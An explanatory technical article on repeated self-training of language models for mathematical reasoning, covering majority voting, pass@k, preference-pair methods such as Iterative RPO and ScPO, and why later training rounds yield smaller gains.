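# Repeated self-training for reasoning in language models: why later rounds add less, and what happens to majority voting

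## Self-training, single answers and majority votes

Self-training improves a machine-learning model by training it on examples that it produced itself. For a language model that works on mathematics or logic, the examples are written solutions. The model writes many solutions to each training problem, and developers use some rule to select the promising ones and train the model on them. They can then repeat the cycle with the improved model. Each cycle is called a round (or an "iteration" in many papers). The method appeals to developers because good solutions by human experts are scarce and expensive, whereas a model can write solutions in bulk.

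In experiments with several rounds of self-training, the first round usually brings most of the improvement. In some experiments, later rounds keep improving the model's single answers, while the accuracy of a majority vote over many answers does not change. The difference between a single answer and a vote comes from how a language model produces text.

### How a model produces an answer

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the problem and the text so far. The probability of a whole solution $y$ to a problem $x$ is the product of these step-by-step probabilities:

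$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

The model therefore defines a probability distribution over every solution it could write, and there is more than one way to get an answer from it.

Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step, so it produces one fixed solution per problem. That solution may not be the most probable one overall, because likely early tokens can lead to a point where no continuation is likely.

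Sampling picks each token at random in accordance with its probability. A setting called temperature controls how much chance enters. The model computes a raw score $z_i$ for each token $i$, and temperature $T$ divides the scores before they become probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

If two candidate tokens have scores of 2 and 1, the higher-scoring token has a probability of 73% at temperature 1, 88% at 0.5 and 62% at 2. Lowering the temperature therefore brings sampling closer to greedy decoding, and raising it makes the sampled solutions more varied.

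Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) proposed majority voting, under the name self-consistency, in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. They sampled 40 solutions to each problem and returned the most common final answer. They reasoned that a problem usually has several valid routes to its one correct answer, while incorrect solutions are less likely to reach the same answer. With PaLM-540B, a Google model of that period, greedy decoding solved 56.5% of the problems in a test of school mathematics and majority voting solved 74.4%. The difference, here 17.9 percentage points, is the vote gain. Weighting each solution by its length-adjusted probability did no better than simple counting.

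A vote ignores how a solution reached its answer. What counts is the total probability of an answer $a$, summed over all the reasoning texts $r$ that end in it:

$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_{r} p(r, a \mid x)$$

*Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) proves that, as the number of samples grows, the vote settles on the answer with the highest total probability. The further that answer leads the runner-up, the fewer samples this takes. Extra samples therefore stop helping fairly soon. In tests of Minerva, a mathematical version of PaLM, *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022) found that the vote reached 97% of its eventual accuracy at 16 samples for school problems and 64 for competition problems.

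### Four scores from eight answers

In one problem that Wang and colleagues used, a cyclist named Henry stops twice on a 60-mile trip, first after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end. The task is to find the distance between the stops, which is 25 miles. PaLM's greedy solution subtracted 20 from 60 but did not subtract the last 15 miles, so it gave 40, although sampled solutions reached 25.

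Suppose we sample eight solutions to this problem from a model, and their final answers are 25, 25, 25, 40, 40, 45, 35 and 5. Researchers score a model like this in four ways and average each score over all the problems in a test.

Greedy accuracy looks only at the single greedy solution. If that solution gives 40, the problem counts as failed, whatever the samples contain.

Sampled accuracy, or pass@1, is the chance that one randomly drawn solution is right. Three of the eight are, so the estimate is 37.5%.

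Majority-vote accuracy over $k$ samples, written maj@k, is the fraction of problems for which the most frequent answer is correct. Here 25 wins with three votes against two for 40, so the problem counts as solved under maj@8. The winning answer needs more votes than any other answer, but not more than half of all votes. Its vote share is its fraction of all the samples, here three eighths.

The last score, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of $k$ solutions is right. It equals the accuracy of a perfect judge who always recognises a correct solution among the $k$, so no method of choosing among those samples can beat it. Chen and colleagues introduced the usual estimator in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021). With $n$ samples of which $c$ are correct, it is

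$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

The fraction is the probability that $k$ solutions drawn from the $n$ are all wrong. For $k = 4$ in the example, it is 5/70, so pass@4 is about 93%. Substituting the observed 37.5% for $p$ in $1-(1-p)^4$ would give 85%, and Chen and colleagues warned that this shortcut consistently underestimates the true value.

A small change to the wrong answers shows how much the scores can differ. Suppose the eight solutions instead end in 25, 25, 25, 40, 40, 40, 40 and 45.

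| Score | Wrong answers scattered | Wrong answers agree |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions | 3 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Sampled accuracy (pass@1) | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| pass@4 | 93% | 93% |
| pass@8 | 100% | 100% |
| Vote share of the winning answer | 37.5% | 50% |
| maj@8 | solved | failed |

Sampled accuracy depends on the right answer's probability, while the majority vote is correct when that probability is higher than any other single answer's. In the right-hand column, the vote fails even though the winning answer has a larger share than before.

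### The loop and its selection signal

Most methods of repeated self-training follow the same procedure. They start with a model $M_0$ and a set of problems. In round $t$, they sample several solutions to each problem from the current model $M_t$, use a selection signal to choose the solutions worth learning from, and train on those to obtain $M_{t+1}$. They then repeat the process with the new model.

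Developers vary this basic procedure. Some return to the original model before each training step, so that only the data improve from round to round, while others continue from the latest model. Some train only on the good solutions. Others form preference pairs, each with a good and a bad solution to the same problem, and train the model to favour the good one.

If the signal is a plain yes or no, the aim of a round has a simple form. Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, showed that the ideal result is the model's current distribution with the rejected solutions removed and the accepted ones scaled up in proportion:

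$$q(y \mid x) \propto r(x, y)\, p(y \mid x)$$

where $r$ is 1 for an accepted solution and 0 for a rejected one. A solution that the model never writes cannot enter the training data by this route.

The selection signal can come from three sources. One is gold labels, which are known correct answers to the training problems. A solution passes if its final answer matches the label. This is a reliable check of the answer, but it doesn't check the reasoning, so a flawed argument that reaches the right answer also passes. Gold labels also require someone to have solved the problems beforehand.

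An outside reward model is a separate model that scores solutions without an answer key, usually after training on human judgements. Prasad, Yuan and colleagues (2025) caution in *Self-Consistency Preference Optimization* that such models can incorrectly score solutions to problems unlike those in their training data.

The remaining option is to take the training signal from the model itself. The model can grade its own solutions, or the signal can come from a vote among them. In a vote, the most frequent answer becomes a pseudo-label, which replaces the gold label, and solutions that end in that answer count as good. Voting works only where a program can check whether two answers match, as *Semantic Voting* (2025) points out, so it suits numbers and multiple-choice options but not essays. In the first version of the cyclist example, voting selects the same three solutions as the gold label.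 In the second version, it selects the four solutions that end in 40, so the model trains on a wrong answer.

### From voting to repeated training

Repeated self-training and majority voting both appeared in March 2022. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) had GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, write one solution per problem. They kept the solutions that matched the gold labels, trained the original model on them, and repeated the process until accuracy levelled off. On a test of everyday knowledge, accuracy rose from 36.6% to 68.8%. The process stalled once the model stopped solving new training problems, because failed problems added nothing to the training data. To address this, they showed the model the correct answer to each problem it had missed and asked for reasoning that led to it, which raised accuracy to 72.5%. On school mathematics, the full method raised accuracy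 only from 3.1% to 10.7%.

Wang and colleagues suggested in their conclusion that using votes to generate training data could improve a model's single answers. Zelikman and colleagues likewise noted that a vote might replace the gold labels. Huang, Gu and colleagues (2022) tried this on PaLM-540B in *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve*. They sampled 32 solutions per training question, kept every solution that ended in the most frequent answer, and trained the model on them for one round without any gold labels.

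| PaLM-540B | One greedy answer | Majority vote | Vote gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 56.5% | 74.4% | 17.9 points |
| After one round | 73.5% | 82.1% | 8.6 points |

After training, a single answer was almost as accurate as a vote had been before. Voting accuracy also improved, but by less than half as much as single-answer accuracy, so the gain from voting shrank. Huang and colleagues also found that the best temperature for voting rose from 0.7 before training to 1.2 after it, which they attributed to less variety in the model's output. *Self-Training Large Language Models with Confident Reasoning* (2025) sets out one interpretation of such methods, which is that they build into the model a gain that used to require extra computation when answering.

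Singh and colleagues used gold labels and several rounds of training. Their method, ReST-EM, sampled 32 solutions to each competition problem from Google's PaLM 2 and kept at most ten correct ones per problem, so that easy problems would not dominate the data. Most of the gain came in the first round. Accuracy with one answer was 41% after the second round and 41.9% after the third. A single round with three times as many sampled solutions reached 40.3%, which suggests that repeated rounds help slightly more than extra data alone. On programming problems, the second round made the model worse. Accuracy on the training problems kept rising, and Singh and colleagues suspected overfitting, meaning that the model was adapting to a small set of problems instead of getting better in general. Accuracy with a majority vote over 64 samples rose from 44.0% for the original model to 48.8% for the trained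 one, but they did not report this accuracy for each round.

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) used a model's own grades as its training signal. They had Llama 2 70B, an openly available model from Meta, answer general requests and grade its answers on a five-point scale, then trained it on pairs of its best-graded and worst-graded answers. Its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, as judged by GPT-4, rose from 9.9% for the starting model to 15.4% after one round of this training and 20.4% after two. Mathematics and logical reasoning were among the areas that did not show a similar improvement.

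Two later methods applied preference pairs to reasoning problems. Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, used gold labels to choose the preferred solution in each pair, while Prasad and colleagues used the model's own votes. Since 2025, researchers have also used the vote as a reward for reinforcement learning. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), the model earns a reward whenever a solution agrees with its current majority answer, and it is trained through small continual updates instead of a few large rounds.

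### The tests, and the puzzle

These experiments repeatedly use three tests. GSM8K contains school-level word problems that take two to eight calculation steps, with 7,473 for training and 1,319 for testing. MATH has 7,500 training and 5,000 test problems from high-school competitions. ARC-Challenge contains difficult multiple-choice science questions.

GSM8K, MATH and ARC-Challenge do not separate the leading models of 2026. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports that the best scores on GSM8K and MATH had passed 90% by 2025. *Benchmark Health Index* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ranked 158 tests by how informative they still were, and GSM8K came 140th. PaLM-540B had already reached 88.7% on ARC-Challenge with majority voting in 2022, which left little room for improvement. The tests remain useful for comparing a model with its earlier versions, provided its initial score is well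 below the maximum, as it was for the models in the early self-training experiments.

On these tests, Pang and colleagues found that each round added less greedy accuracy than the one before. Prasad and colleagues found that a second round of training on the model's own votes still raised greedy accuracy on GSM8K and MATH, but the accuracy of an eight-sample vote stayed level or fell slightly. Both scores come from the same distribution over solutions, and both rose in the single round that Huang and colleagues ran. If later rounds simply made a model better at mathematics, the vote's accuracy should have kept rising too.

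## How one round of training on a model's own preference pairs works

Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization (Iterative RPO), by Pang and colleagues, and Self-Consistency Preference Optimization (ScPO), by Prasad and colleagues, both run the loop described above on preference pairs. Iterative RPO sorts the pairs by gold labels, while ScPO sorts them by votes. The two methods have almost the same loss function, the quantity that training reduces.

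### Pairs from an answer key

Pang and colleagues started with Llama-2-70B-Chat, a Meta model already trained to follow instructions, and the training problems of GSM8K. In the first round, the model sampled 30 solutions to each problem at a temperature of 0.8. A program compared each final answer with the dataset's correct answer and put the solution on that problem's list of winners or list of losers. The model never solved some of the problems, so the researchers also added the dataset's human-written solution to each problem's list of winners.

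They then formed ten pairs per problem by matching the lists of winners and losers in order, returning to the top of a list whenever it ran out. For example, if four of the 30 samples are right, the human solution brings the number of winners to five. Each winner appears in two pairs, and ten of the 26 losers are used. A problem with no wrong solutions gives no pairs. After removing texts that were too long, the researchers had between 55,000 and 60,000 pairs for the round.

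For MATH, Pang and colleagues sampled 20 solutions and formed 15 pairs per problem. ARC-Challenge has no human-written reasoning, so they dropped any question that the model never answered correctly. Its questions usually have four options, so a random guess is right about a quarter of the time. Some of the preferred ARC solutions therefore reached the right answer by luck, despite bad reasoning, but accuracy still rose.

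### The loss, term by term

The training method behind both systems comes from *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), or DPO. It starts from a trade-off in which a model should earn a high reward $r(x,y)$ for its solutions but stay close to a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives the exact optimum:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

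Here $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one, and $\beta$ controls how strongly moving away from the reference is penalized. Solving for the reward gives $\beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the problem, which cancels when we compare two solutions to the same problem. The model's own probabilities, relative to the reference's, can therefore replace a separate reward model. DPO treats the chance that one solution beats another as $\sigma(r_1 - r_2)$, where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the solutions' rewards and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. It then trains the model to make the recorded preferences as likely as possible.

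Iterative RPO adds a second term. For one pair, its loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{M_\theta(y^w \mid x)}{M_t(y^w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{M_\theta(y^l \mid x)}{M_t(y^l \mid x)}\right) - \alpha\,\frac{\log M_\theta(y^w \mid x)}{|y^w|}$$

Here $x$ is the problem, $y^w$ is the preferred solution and $y^l$ is the rejected one. Each solution includes its reasoning and final answer. $M_t$, the model that generated the samples, stays fixed during the round and acts as the reference. $M_\theta$, the model being trained, starts as a copy of $M_t$. At the start of a round, both fractions therefore equal 1, $\sigma$ equals 0.5, and the first term is $\log 2$, about 0.69. The term shrinks as the preferred solution gains probability relative to the rejected one.

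The coefficient $\beta$ controls how far the model moves before a pair has little influence on it. A pair's influence is proportional to one minus the value of $\sigma$, so it fades as the gap between the two solutions' log-probabilities widens. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the value Pang and colleagues used on GSM8K, the influence drops to a tenth of its initial strength once the gap has widened by about 29. With $\beta$ at 0.5, the value in ScPO, a widening of about 6 is enough.

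The second term is a negative log-likelihood, which falls when the preferred solution becomes more probable in absolute terms. Dividing by $|y^w|$, the number of tokens, stops long solutions from dominating. The coefficient $\alpha$ balances the two terms, and Pang and colleagues set it to 1 after trying values from 0.25 to 2.

The second term matters because the first depends only on a difference between the two solutions. Suppose training lowers the log-probability of a 100-token preferred solution from −50 to −60 and that of the rejected solution from −52 to −90. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the first term falls from 0.69 to 0.06, even though the preferred solution has become about 22,000 times less likely. The likelihood term rises from 0.5 to 0.6. This increase is small, but the first term is now too close to zero to fall much further, so the likelihood term can pull the preferred solution's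 probability back up.

### Why the first round gains so much

To separate the effects of the two terms, Pang and colleagues trained the same model for one round in several ways. The table shows greedy accuracy on the test problems.

| Training for one round | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 77.8% | 12.5% |
| Fine-tuning on preferred solutions only | 65.2% | 79.8% | 16.8% |
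| Plain DPO | 61.8% | 82.8% | 12.4% |
| Plain DPO after fine-tuning on preferred solutions | 60.3% | 83.5% | 10.5% |
| DPO with the likelihood term | 73.1% | 84.8% | 17.7% |

Fine-tuning only on preferred solutions is equivalent to one round of STaR. On MATH, this fine-tuning gained 4.3 points, plain DPO gained nothing, and the full method, which combines the two, gained 5.2. On ARC-Challenge, fine-tuning gained 2 points, plain DPO gained 5, and the full method gained 7. The full method was the best on all three tests, with the clearest advantage on GSM8K.

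The probabilities of the training solutions suggest why. When the model trained only on winners, the losers also became more probable, ending up nearly as probable as the winners. This is plausible for mathematics, where a right and a wrong solution often share most of their text. In the cyclist problem, they may differ by a single subtraction, so training on the right one also reinforces most of the wrong one. Plain DPO separated winners from losers, but on GSM8K it also made the winners less probable, and more so if the model had first fine-tuned on them. Training with both terms in the loss made winners more probable and losers less probable.

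The amount of data mattered less. Doubling the number of pairs raised GSM8K accuracy after one round from 73.1% to 74.8%. Fine-tuning on human-written solutions gave only 63.5%, slightly less than fine-tuning on the model's own correct solutions. A majority vote over 32 samples from the starting model solved 70.7% of the problems, so the model could already reach many right answers. The first round could therefore gain a lot by making the model more likely to produce solutions it could already find, although learning the expected answer format can also account for part of such a gain.

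In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) showed that the probability of preferred answers can fall even without long solutions or large datasets, an effect they call likelihood displacement. They trained three small models with DPO on a single prompt with one-word answers, and the probability of the preferred word fell by between 0.21 and 0.96. Training a model to prefer "No" over "Never" often raised the probability of "Yes". According to their analysis, the effect is stronger when the model's internal representations of the two answers are similar, which may often be true of two attempts at the same mathematics problem. The analysis also supports adding a likelihood term. But when they trained a model to refuse unsafe requests, removing the pairs with the most similar answers worked better than adding the term.

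Newer experiments do not always find a benefit from the likelihood term. Yang, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Probability-Consistent Preference Optimization for Enhanced LLM Reasoning*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on pairs sorted by gold labels. After one round, accuracy on GSM8K was 79.8% with plain DPO and 79.1% with the extra term. They used a higher $\beta$ and a lower learning rate than Pang and colleagues. Both choices limit how far training moves the model, and this may have prevented the problem that the term corrects. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, also saw no benefit when they drew fresh samples often, which they attributed to the probability of their preferred solutions hardly falling. The likelihood term seems to fix a problem that arises in some set-ups, including the one that produced the large gap between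 61.8% and 73.1%.

### What a new reference changes

The model produced by a round, $M_{t+1}$, also replaces $M_t$ as the reference in the loss. This resets both fractions to 1, so in the next round the loss measures change from $M_{t+1}$ rather than from the original model.

The formula for the optimum shows how this adds up. If every round reached its optimum and the rewards stayed the same, each round would multiply a solution's probability by another factor of $\exp(r/\beta)$, apart from rescaling. After $t$ rounds, the result would be

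$$\pi_t(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{t\,r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

If the reference is updated after each round, four rounds at a $\beta$ of 0.1 would move the model as far as one round at 0.025. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) explains that a fixed reference keeps the search near the original model, while an updated reference limits only the size of each step. In its experiments with models that run code to solve mathematics problems, updating the reference gave better results on tests similar to the training problems. A stronger tie to the original model can still help on unrelated tasks, because it limits forgetting.

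A fixed reference can itself slow progress. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports that in long reinforcement-learning runs, the penalty for leaving the reference can come to dominate the loss, which shrinks the updates. Its remedy is to periodically replace the reference with a recent copy of the model. Lanchantin and colleagues found that training on mathematics with a fixed reference also made solutions more likely to collapse to very short texts and lose accuracy. Iterative RPO and ScPO both update the reference every round, so a growing penalty for leaving the original model cannot explain why their later rounds add less.

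Updating the reference has a cost when some preferences are wrong. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026) proves that, in an idealised version of the procedure, each round brings the model closer to the best model $\pi^*$ that the preferences imply:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_{t+1}) \le D_{\text{KL}}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_t) - D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{t+1} \,\|\, \pi_t)$$

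$D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. The inequality means that the remaining distance falls by at least the size of the step. But the quality of the target depends on the preferences that define it. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) points out that if mistaken preferences distort the model in one round, the error carries over because that model becomes the next reference.

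A new round also replaces the training pairs. Lanchantin and colleagues measured how much this helps Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using gold labels and MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH. Average accuracy over sampled solutions rose from 47.4% to 53.7% when all the training samples came from the original model. It reached 58.9% when they updated the sampling model to the latest version every 100 training steps, and updating it at every step did no better, at 58.7%.

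### Pairs from votes

For ScPO, Prasad and colleagues used Llama-3 Base 8B, a smaller model with no instruction training, and sampled eight solutions to each problem. The vote count of a solution, $V(y)$, is the number of samples that end in the same answer. The preferred solution $y^+$ has the most votes and the rejected solution $y^-$ has the fewest. If several solutions share an answer, the program picks one of them at random.

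The program keeps the pair only if the winning answer has enough votes. In the first round, the threshold was half the samples, or four of eight. If the samples did not disagree enough to supply a loser, Prasad and colleagues drew eight more at a temperature of 1.2. They also had a model write new problems in the style of the training set. These problems came without answers, and some had no solution, but the threshold removed any problem whose votes were too scattered.

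Each remaining pair has a weight equal to its vote margin divided by the number of samples $k$:

$$w(x) = \frac{V(y^+) - V(y^-)}{k}$$

The weight multiplies both terms of the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ScPO}} = -w(x)\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{M_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{M_t(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{M_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{M_t(y^- \mid x)}\right) - \frac{\alpha\,w(x)}{|y^+|}\log M_\theta(y^+ \mid x)$$

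With a weight of 1 and gold labels in place of votes, this is the Iterative RPO loss.

Suppose six of eight solutions to the cyclist problem end in 25, one in 40 and one in 45. Six votes pass the threshold of four, so the program picks one of the six solutions as preferred and one of the other two as rejected, say the one that ends in 40. The weight is (6 − 1)/8, or 0.625. Suppose the preferred solution has 100 tokens and a log-probability of −40, and the rejected one has a log-probability of −45. Before training, the DPO term is 0.69 and the likelihood term is 0.40, so the weighted loss is 0.625 × 1.09, or about 0.68. Suppose training moves the log-probabilities to −38 and −47. The preferred solution has gained 2 and the rejected one has lost 2, so with $\beta$ at 0.5 the value inside $\sigma$ is 0.5 × 4 = 2. The DPO term falls to 0.13, the likelihood term falls to 0.38, and the weighted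 loss falls to about 0.32.

If the eight solutions had split five to three, the pair would still pass the threshold, but its weight would be only 0.25. A four-to-four tie has a weight of zero, so the model learns nothing from it.

The same rules can produce a pair with no correct solution in it. In the earlier example, four solutions end in 40, three in 25 and one in 45, so 40 just passes the threshold. The program pairs it with 45, the answer with the fewest votes, and gives the pair a weight of 3/8. The correct answer is 25, so training on this pair favours one wrong answer over another.

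### Choosing the threshold and the weight

Votes are useful here only if answers with more votes are more likely to be correct. Prasad and colleagues measured this with Somers' D, a rank correlation that equals 1 if correct answers always get more votes than incorrect ones and 0 if there is no relation. It was 0.80 on GSM8K and 0.68 on MATH. On GSM8K, it rose with the number of samples, from 0.39 with two to 0.65 with four and 0.89 with sixteen. They chose eight samples to balance reliability against computation.

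A higher threshold gives more reliable pairs but fewer of them. Prasad and colleagues tested this trade-off on MATH, where the starting model was 14.5% accurate. They used the gold labels only to check the quality of the pairs, which they measured as the accuracy of the preferred solutions minus that of the rejected ones.

| Minimum vote share | Accuracy gap within pairs | Training pairs | Accuracy after one round |
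|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18 points | 6,700 | 15.4% |
| 30% | 44 points | 2,400 | 16.3% |
| 50% | 57 points | 1,800 | 17.4% |
| 70% | 68 points | 700 | 14.8% |

With eight samples, a minimum vote share of 10% excludes nothing, because a single vote is already 12.5%. Training on these unfiltered pairs raised accuracy by only one point. Multiplying the number of pairs by the accuracy gap gives the surplus of correctly ordered pairs over reversed ones. This surplus is about 1,200 at the lowest threshold and about 1,000 at half the votes, so filtering up to that point mostly removed pairs that were uninformative or misleading. At 70%, the surplus drops below 500, and Prasad and colleagues suspected that too few pairs remained to train a model with eight billion parameters.

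Self-Consistency Preference Optimization (ScPO) chose the threshold by measuring accuracy on about 800 problems with known answers, held out from the training data, and used the same problems to decide when to stop training. The experiment therefore relied on some gold labels, even though ScPO built its preference pairs without them.

The weight had a smaller effect than the threshold. In Prasad and colleagues' experiments, weighting the loss instead of giving every pair a weight of 1 raised greedy accuracy after one round from 58.5% to 61.0% on GSM8K and from 15.9% to 17.4% on MATH. After a second round, the weighted loss was still ahead by about one point on both tests. Prasad and colleagues conclude that the weighted loss was better in all cases, but on MATH, an eight-sample vote after the second round was right 25.6% of the time without weights and 24.6% with them.

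Rejected solutions were important in ScPO too. Prasad and colleagues reached 61.0% on GSM8K after one round of training on pairs chosen by votes, but only 53.5% when they fine-tuned the same model on majority solutions alone, as Huang and colleagues had done with PaLM. Pairs chosen by an outside reward model gave 48.7%. Pairs chosen by gold label gave 61.4%, almost the same as pairs chosen by votes.

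### Later ways of choosing pairs

Iterative RPO and ScPO consider only the final answer when they match winners with losers. Yang and colleagues instead matched each wrong solution with a right one that closely resembled it. They first looked for the right solutions that would need the fewest edits to turn into the wrong one. Among these, they chose the solution in which the shared tokens had the most similar probabilities. Each shared token scores

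$$c = \exp\!\left(-\left|\log p_{\text{right}} - \log p_{\text{wrong}}\right|\right)$$

and the sum of these scores, divided by the length of the wrong solution, also serves as the weight of the pair in the loss. In a shopping problem, solutions that set out the calculation in the same way scored 0.79 together, while solutions with different wording scored between 0.53 and 0.56. A matched pair therefore isolates the mistake better.

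Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved 30.8% of MATH-500 before training and 32.2% after one round with this method. Training on pairs chosen by gold label alone lowered the score to 29.4%, which is 14 fewer problems than with this method. The gains were smaller on the stronger Qwen2.5 models. Razin and colleagues found that similarity makes preferred answers lose probability, so matching similar solutions seems to go against their advice. However, the two works measure similarity differently, and Yang and colleagues kept the likelihood term, which counteracts that loss. With plain DPO on the same matched pairs, accuracy on MATH-500 was 30.4%.

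*Decomposing the Delta* (2026) selects pairs whose reasoning differs greatly in quality. Step coherence was the most useful criterion. The 5,000 pairs with the largest differences trained a model about as well as the full set of 16,500. Making more pairs from the same samples appears to help little. Lanchantin and colleagues paired every right solution to a problem with every wrong one and got nearly the same results as with one random pair.

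Other papers turn votes into a training signal differently. *Semantic Voting* extends the contrast between the highest-scored and lowest-scored answers to open-ended tasks. It trains with plain DPO, on the grounds that DPO tolerates some mislabelled pairs. *RESTRAIN* (2025) treats every sampled answer as a possible pseudo-label and weights it by its votes. In the example where 40 wins the vote, the correct answer keeps three eighths of the weight, whereas ScPO would leave it out.

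*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines several such changes in a method called PC-Dr.DPO. The method trains on the test problems without their answers and replaces the large rounds of ScPO with many small ones. At every training step, the latest model writes 32 solutions per problem and also becomes the new reference. When the vote on a problem is close, the loss gives more weight to pairs that the model already ranks the same way as the vote. The model learns little from these pairs, so it changes less on problems where a new set of samples might produce a different winning answer.

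PC-Dr.DPO also replaces the simple vote count. For each answer, it adds up how much the last update raised the log-probability of the solutions that reached it, then picks the answer with the highest total. With Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, average accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 63.5% to 73.3%. Accuracy reached 71.4% with ordinary vote counting and 72.3% when the loss treated close and clear votes alike. These adjustments make training less sensitive to chance differences between samples, but they cannot detect a popular answer that is wrong.

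## Accuracy round by round, with one answer and with a vote

### Four rounds with gold labels

Pang and colleagues trained Llama-2-70B-Chat on GSM8K for four rounds and measured its greedy accuracy after each round. They also took a majority vote over 32 samples, but only before training and after rounds 3 and 4.

| GSM8K | Greedy accuracy | Gain in points | Cut in remaining errors | Vote of 32 |
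|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.6% | – | – | 70.7% |
| Round 1 | 73.1% | 17.5 | 39% | – |
| Round 2 | 78.0% | 4.9 | 18% | – |
| Round 3 | 81.1% | 3.1 | 14% | 88.2% |
| Round 4 | 81.6% | 0.5 | 3% | 88.7% |

The first round produced two thirds of the total gain, and the fourth added half a point. Some slowing is unavoidable, because a model that already solves 80% of a test can gain at most 20 points. The fourth column therefore shows each gain as a share of the errors that remained before the round. The untrained model failed on 44.4% of the problems, and the first round cut those failures by 39%. If every round had done the same, greedy accuracy would have reached 94% after round 4. The percentage cut shrank each round, so the limited room for improvement cannot explain the whole slowdown. A constant cut would be hard to sustain, though, because the problems left after a round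 are probably harder than the ones it fixed.

The gains also shrank on the other two tests, where Pang and colleagues ran three rounds.

| | ARC-Challenge, greedy | ARC-Challenge, vote of 32 | MATH, greedy | MATH, vote of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 77.8% | 82.9% | 12.5% | 18.8% |
| Round 1 | 84.8% | – | 17.7% | – |
| Round 2 | 86.2% | – | 19.9% | – |
| Round 3 | 86.7% | 87.9% | 20.8% | 29.1% |

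On MATH, the gain in greedy accuracy fell from 5.2 points in round 1 to 2.2 in round 2 and 0.9 in round 3, even though the model still failed on 79% of the problems after round 3.

Pang and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.8 in the first two rounds, then raised it to 1.3 on GSM8K and ARC-Challenge and to 1.0 on MATH so that the improved model would keep producing enough wrong solutions. The later gains might have been even smaller without this increase.

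The second round raised accuracy on GSM8K from 73.1% to 78.0%. The extra training data accounts for about 1.7 of those 4.9 points, since doubling the pairs in the first round gave 74.8%. The other 3.2 came from drawing new samples from the improved model and training it further. Pang and colleagues read the shrinking gains as a sign of an upper limit, "especially as we are iterating across a fixed number of prompts".

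The votes allow a comparison of the vote gain before and after training.

| Vote gain, 32 samples | Before training | After the last round |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 15.1 points | 7.1 points |
| ARC-Challenge | 5.1 points | 1.2 points |
| MATH | 6.3 points | 8.3 points |

On GSM8K and ARC-Challenge, single-answer accuracy improved more than majority-vote accuracy, so the gain from voting shrank. On MATH, that gain grew, because majority-vote accuracy rose by 10.3 points and greedy accuracy by 8.3. Repeated training therefore does not always reduce the gain from voting, at least while a model still gets most test problems wrong.

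Training raised majority-vote accuracy on GSM8K by 18 points, so the vote was not flat here either. Without vote figures for rounds 1 and 2, we can't tell when the increase happened. Between rounds 3 and 4, majority-vote and greedy accuracy both rose by half a point.

### Newer models and other selection signals

The gains shrink in much the same way with models newer than Llama-2, which dates from 2023. In *Better, Faster*, Zhong, Ding and colleagues (2026) reran Iterative RPO on three sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of open models from Alibaba. They first fine-tuned each model on 1,000 worked solutions from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, then ran three rounds with ten samples per problem. They used GSM8K and MedQA, a set of difficult medical questions.

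| Greedy accuracy | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, 1.5 billion parameters | 63.99% | 70.51% | 75.51% | 75.36% |
| GSM8K, 3 billion | 77.18% | 85.37% | 86.66% | 87.19% |
| GSM8K, 7 billion | 83.93% | 91.43% | 91.95% | 91.87% |
| MedQA, 1.5 billion | 38.10% | 39.04% | 41.08% | 43.91% |
| MedQA, 3 billion | 49.02% | 47.99% | 49.33% | 49.10% |
| MedQA, 7 billion | 62.45% | 64.26% | 63.24% | 60.57% |

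Averaged over all six rows, the three rounds added 3.98, 1.53 and 0.04 points. The two exceptions were both on MedQA, where the smallest model gained more with every round and the largest ended up below its starting point.

Extra rounds can also lower accuracy on tasks outside the training set. When Zhong and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model on GSM8K math problems and tested it on MedQA medical questions, it scored 52.6% after the first round, 48.4% after the second and 41.3% after the third. Its GSM8K accuracy barely changed over the second and third rounds.

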